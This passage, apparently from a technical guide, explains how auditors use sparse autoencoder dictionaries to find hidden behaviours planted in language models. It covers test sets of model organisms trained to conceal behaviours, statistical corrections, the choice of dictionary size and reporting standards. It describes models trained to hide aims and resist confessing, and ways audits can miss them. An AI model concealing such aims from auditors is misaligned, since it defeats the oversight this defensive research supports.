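For the second step, suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts are dangerous and the auditor has two detectors, one that pools a whole topic and one that uses a few narrow latents. The figures are invented:

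| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Dangerous transcripts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 |
| Narrow | 60% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 |

The broad detector catches 35 more dangerous transcripts than the narrow one but raises about 1,900 more false alarms. It is the better choice if catching one more dangerous transcript is worth checking about 54 harmless ones, as it probably is for nerve agents. An auditor who is about to accuse a developer of hiding something might prefer the narrow detector.

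The probe in the sixth step should use the same tokens as the latents. If it outperforms them, the auditor should use the probe for the known target.

### Tuning on planted behaviours

An auditor should tune a method on one set of test models and score it on another. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models, covering six of the 14 planted behaviours, for developing tools. They also found that a tool can produce accurate clues without helping the agent that reads them. The agent might rarely use the tool, fail to separate the clues from noise, or fail to turn them into a hypothesis. A test of granularity should therefore include whoever will read the latents in the real audit, because a million-latent dictionary might contain the right latent but have too many others for that reader to find it.

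Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty about a method's success rate. If a method finds the behaviour in all 20 test models, its true success rate could still be 86%, since a method with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

The auditor also needs controls, because fine-tuning changes many things besides the planted behaviour. *CleanScore* (2026) addresses this in a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model saw test questions during training. The researchers leaked 100 questions into a model's training data and kept another 100 out, to compare the two groups within one model. An auditor of hidden behaviours could similarly fine-tune a second model on harmless data of the same kind and check whether the method flags that model too.

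Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted their seven training methods so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily four internal tools found the behaviour. Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers included the examples in a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural problem would arise. They were generally much harder to find when a model had learned the behaviour from another model's outputs. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

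In *AuditBench*, tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents that described a hidden behaviour and given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing it. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. An auditor who tuned only on the document-trained models could end up with a granularity suited to the traces that this training method leaves.

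More realistic test models would help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends, among other things, merging the altered model's weights partway back towards the original's, but warns that researchers could over-optimise its measures of realism. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. An auditor who measures $d = 0.80$ on planted behaviours should therefore also report how much evidence a clean result would provide if $d$ were much lower.

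The planted behaviours should also be about as broad as the behaviour the audit's claim covers, since narrow and broad targets may favour different dictionary sizes. An auditor who tunes the dictionary size on a planted fixation with submarines and then searches for a general tendency to deceive may be using the wrong level of granularity.

### Chance findings in large dictionaries

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found locations in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar risks in interpretability.

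Suppose an auditor compares transcripts in which a model misbehaved with ordinary ones and tests every latent for a difference. If each irrelevant latent has a 0.001 chance of passing the test, the expected number of chance findings is 0.001 times the number of latents. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false finding, here 5%, by the number of tests:

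| Latents tested | Expected chance findings at 0.001 | Corrected threshold per latent | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16 | 0.000003 | 4.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,049 | 0.00000005 | 5.3 |

The last column gives how far a difference must lie from zero, in units of its own random variation, to pass the corrected test.

An auditor who is looking for leads can use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to 512 very active latents in Pythia-70M to find those related to whether a text was positive or negative. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 latents, of which no more than about 13 should be false on average. The guarantee assumes that a normal approximation fits the latents well, which is doubtful for units that are inactive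 on most text. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once among the things statisticians could still contribute.

Neither correction removes patterns that a random network would also produce. To check for these, the auditor can repeat the analysis on models with randomised weights, and can also shuffle the transcripts' labels. With 20 such controls, the auditor can record only the highest-scoring latent in each. If the best latent in the real analysis beats the best in all 20 controls, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest that 20 controls allow. This p-value already accounts for the search through the whole dictionary, even across a million tests.

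### Diluted signals

A large dictionary also weakens true signals by spreading them over more latents. Take 1,000 transcripts with misbehaviour and 1,000 ordinary ones, and a concept that is active in 200 of the first set and 100 of the second. If a latent is active in $a$ transcripts of one set and $b$ of the other, the difference in standard errors is roughly

$$z \approx \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

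A single latent for the concept gives $100/\sqrt{300} \approx 5.8$, enough to pass even among a million latents. If the concept instead splits evenly into 20 latents that never fire on the same transcript, each is active in 10 transcripts with misbehaviour and 5 ordinary ones, which gives $5/\sqrt{15} \approx 1.3$. None of them comes close to passing, although together they contain the same information as the single latent. To detect one of them among a million latents, the auditor would need about 17 times as many transcripts.

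Testing groups of latents recovers most of the lost power. If the auditor counts the transcripts on which any of the 20 latents fires, the totals are again 200 and 100, and $z$ returns to 5.8. Dividing a million latents into groups of 20 also cuts the number of tests to about 52,000, which lowers the required $z$ from 5.3 to about 4.8.

This works only if the groups are well chosen. Suppose a group contains 12 of the right latents and eight unrelated ones, each of which is active in 10 transcripts of each set, with no overlap. The totals become 200 and 140, $z$ falls to 3.3 and the auditor misses the concept. The auditor also has to form the groups before seeing which latents are associated with the misbehaviour, for example by similarity of direction or label, because a group chosen afterwards can match the misbehaviour by chance. A positive result applies to the whole group and doesn't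 identify which of its latents matter.

### Agreement between independent methods

In 1981 the philosopher of science William Wimsatt argued that a result is more trustworthy when several independent methods detect it, and called such results robust. Different methods tend to fail in different ways, so they are unlikely to produce the same error. If two independent methods each give a false alarm 5% of the time, both will do so only 0.25% of the time.

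Wimsatt also warned that methods can look independent when they are not. Suppose the first method gives false alarms 5% of the time, and four-fifths of those come from a flaw that the second method shares. Both will then give the same false alarm at least 4% of the time, so the second method adds almost nothing. Dictionaries trained on the same activations are only partly independent, because they share a layer and training text, and most use a similar sparsity penalty.

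| Second check | What it shares with the first dictionary |
|---|---|
| Same design with a new seed | Activations, training text and training loss |
| Another dictionary size or design | Activations and usually training text |
| Linear probe with new labelled examples | Activations from the same layer |
| Reading a latent from the model's weights | The latent itself |
| Behavioural test with edited prompts | Only the model |

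Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a way to read a latent from the weights without running any text. They compare the latent's direction with the model's output matrix to see which words it makes more likely, and its encoder pattern with the input matrix to see which words switch it on. To test the predictions, they paired latents that the method had linked to particular words with similar-sized latents that had no clear word. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the linked latent changed the predicted word's score more than removing the other one. An auditor could use the method to check a label that came from example passages, but it suits only some latents. In the two Gemma 2 models, on average about a quarter of latents passed the test for words they promote, and a latent for a broad idea such as deception may not favour any particular words. The method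 also cannot reveal a concept that has no latent in the dictionary.

If a warning sign appears only at the coarser level, dilution or absorption may be the cause, and the auditor should pool the finer latents and test again. If it appears only at the finer level, the small dictionary may have no latent for the concept, or the finding may be due to chance. Testing on new transcripts can help tell which.

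### Choosing a level after the fact

Developers and auditors can both have a reason to prefer one level over another. A developer wants a clean result. Suppose a model has a dangerous aim, five dictionary sizes are all defensible, and each has an independent 30% chance of missing the aim. The chance that at least one size gives a clean result is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. An auditor may instead want a striking finding. If a harmless model has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each size, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Both figures are smaller when results from different sizes are correlated, as they usually are, but the reader of a report that mentions only one size cannot know how many others someone tried.

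In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices can matter for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that are supposed to explain one behaviour. The behaviour was GPT-2 Small's ability to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale combined seven kinds of analytic choice, took every option from published software, and set the plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its main layers and size, of the kind a developer might file with a regulator.

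If $N$ combinations produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The disagreement rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of combinations, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next, produced by 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. An analyst who preferred either answer could have found defensible settings that produced it. Fixing the measure used to evaluate circuits, which was the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement rate only to 59.4%.

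Coarser statements were more stable. The disagreement rate, $F$, was 76.8% for the most detailed statements and 57.3% for the least detailed, partly because coarser statements leave fewer ways to disagree. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and among circuits of the same size the rate was 27.5%. The study covers only one task in one small model. Nobody has run the same test on SAE dictionaries of different sizes, but an auditor could. If seven of ten defensible dictionaries supported a claim and three did not, $F$ would be 47%. Mahale would accept a claim only if the most common answer reached a share fixed in advance. The lowest share used in the study was 80%, so this claim, at 70%, would fail.

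Registering the plan in advance removes much of this freedom. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) compares the situation with psychology, where researchers could make weak evidence look strong through flexible decisions about what to exclude, when to stop and which model to fit. Clinical trials have long had to be registered. In an audit, the auditor could deposit the plan with a third party before getting access to the target model. The auditor could still explore other levels afterwards, as long as they label those results as exploratory and test them on new transcripts.

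### What a report should disclose

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats measurement choices as part of the evidence for an interpretation. On that view, a finding from a dictionary is incomplete without the details of the dictionary. A report should give at least:

- the claim, the model version and the text on which the auditor tested it
- the layer, and whether the analysis used single tokens or pooled them
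- the dictionary's size, L0, design, training text and seed, the number of latents that ever fire, and the reconstruction error
- how the latents got their labels, and how the labels scored against shuffled ones
- every level of granularity that the auditor tried, including those that gave no result, and when the auditor chose the main one
- the number of latents or groups tested, and the correction for that number
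- recall and false alarms on planted behaviours, with margins of error and a description of how the behaviours were trained in
- the results at the coarser and finer levels, from the linear probe and from the random-weight controls
- other explanations that fit the evidence equally well

Claims of absence need the most careful wording, because none of these methods can show that a model has no hidden aim. An auditor could write that a registered search of 5,000 transcripts, using a dictionary of 65,536 latents, found no sign of a hidden aim, and that the same search found 16 of 20 planted aims. These details let readers judge how much weight to give the result.

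The EU AI Act does not appear to require this much detail. Annex IV requires developers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. These provisions, which Mahale quotes from the version amended in 2026, do not specify a dictionary size or any other level of granularity. Other laws and technical standards could be more specific, but interpretability researchers are still asking for common rules. Mahale cites a 2026 paper in which Lan and colleagues call for auditing guidelines after two groups reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour.

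Under Mahale's proposal, a developer would list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, publish the program that turns results into claims, and report what share of the settings support each claim. The regulator would not have to decide which granularity is correct. But because the developer chooses the settings, the regulator would need to check that the list includes the dictionary sizes most likely to reveal a problem.
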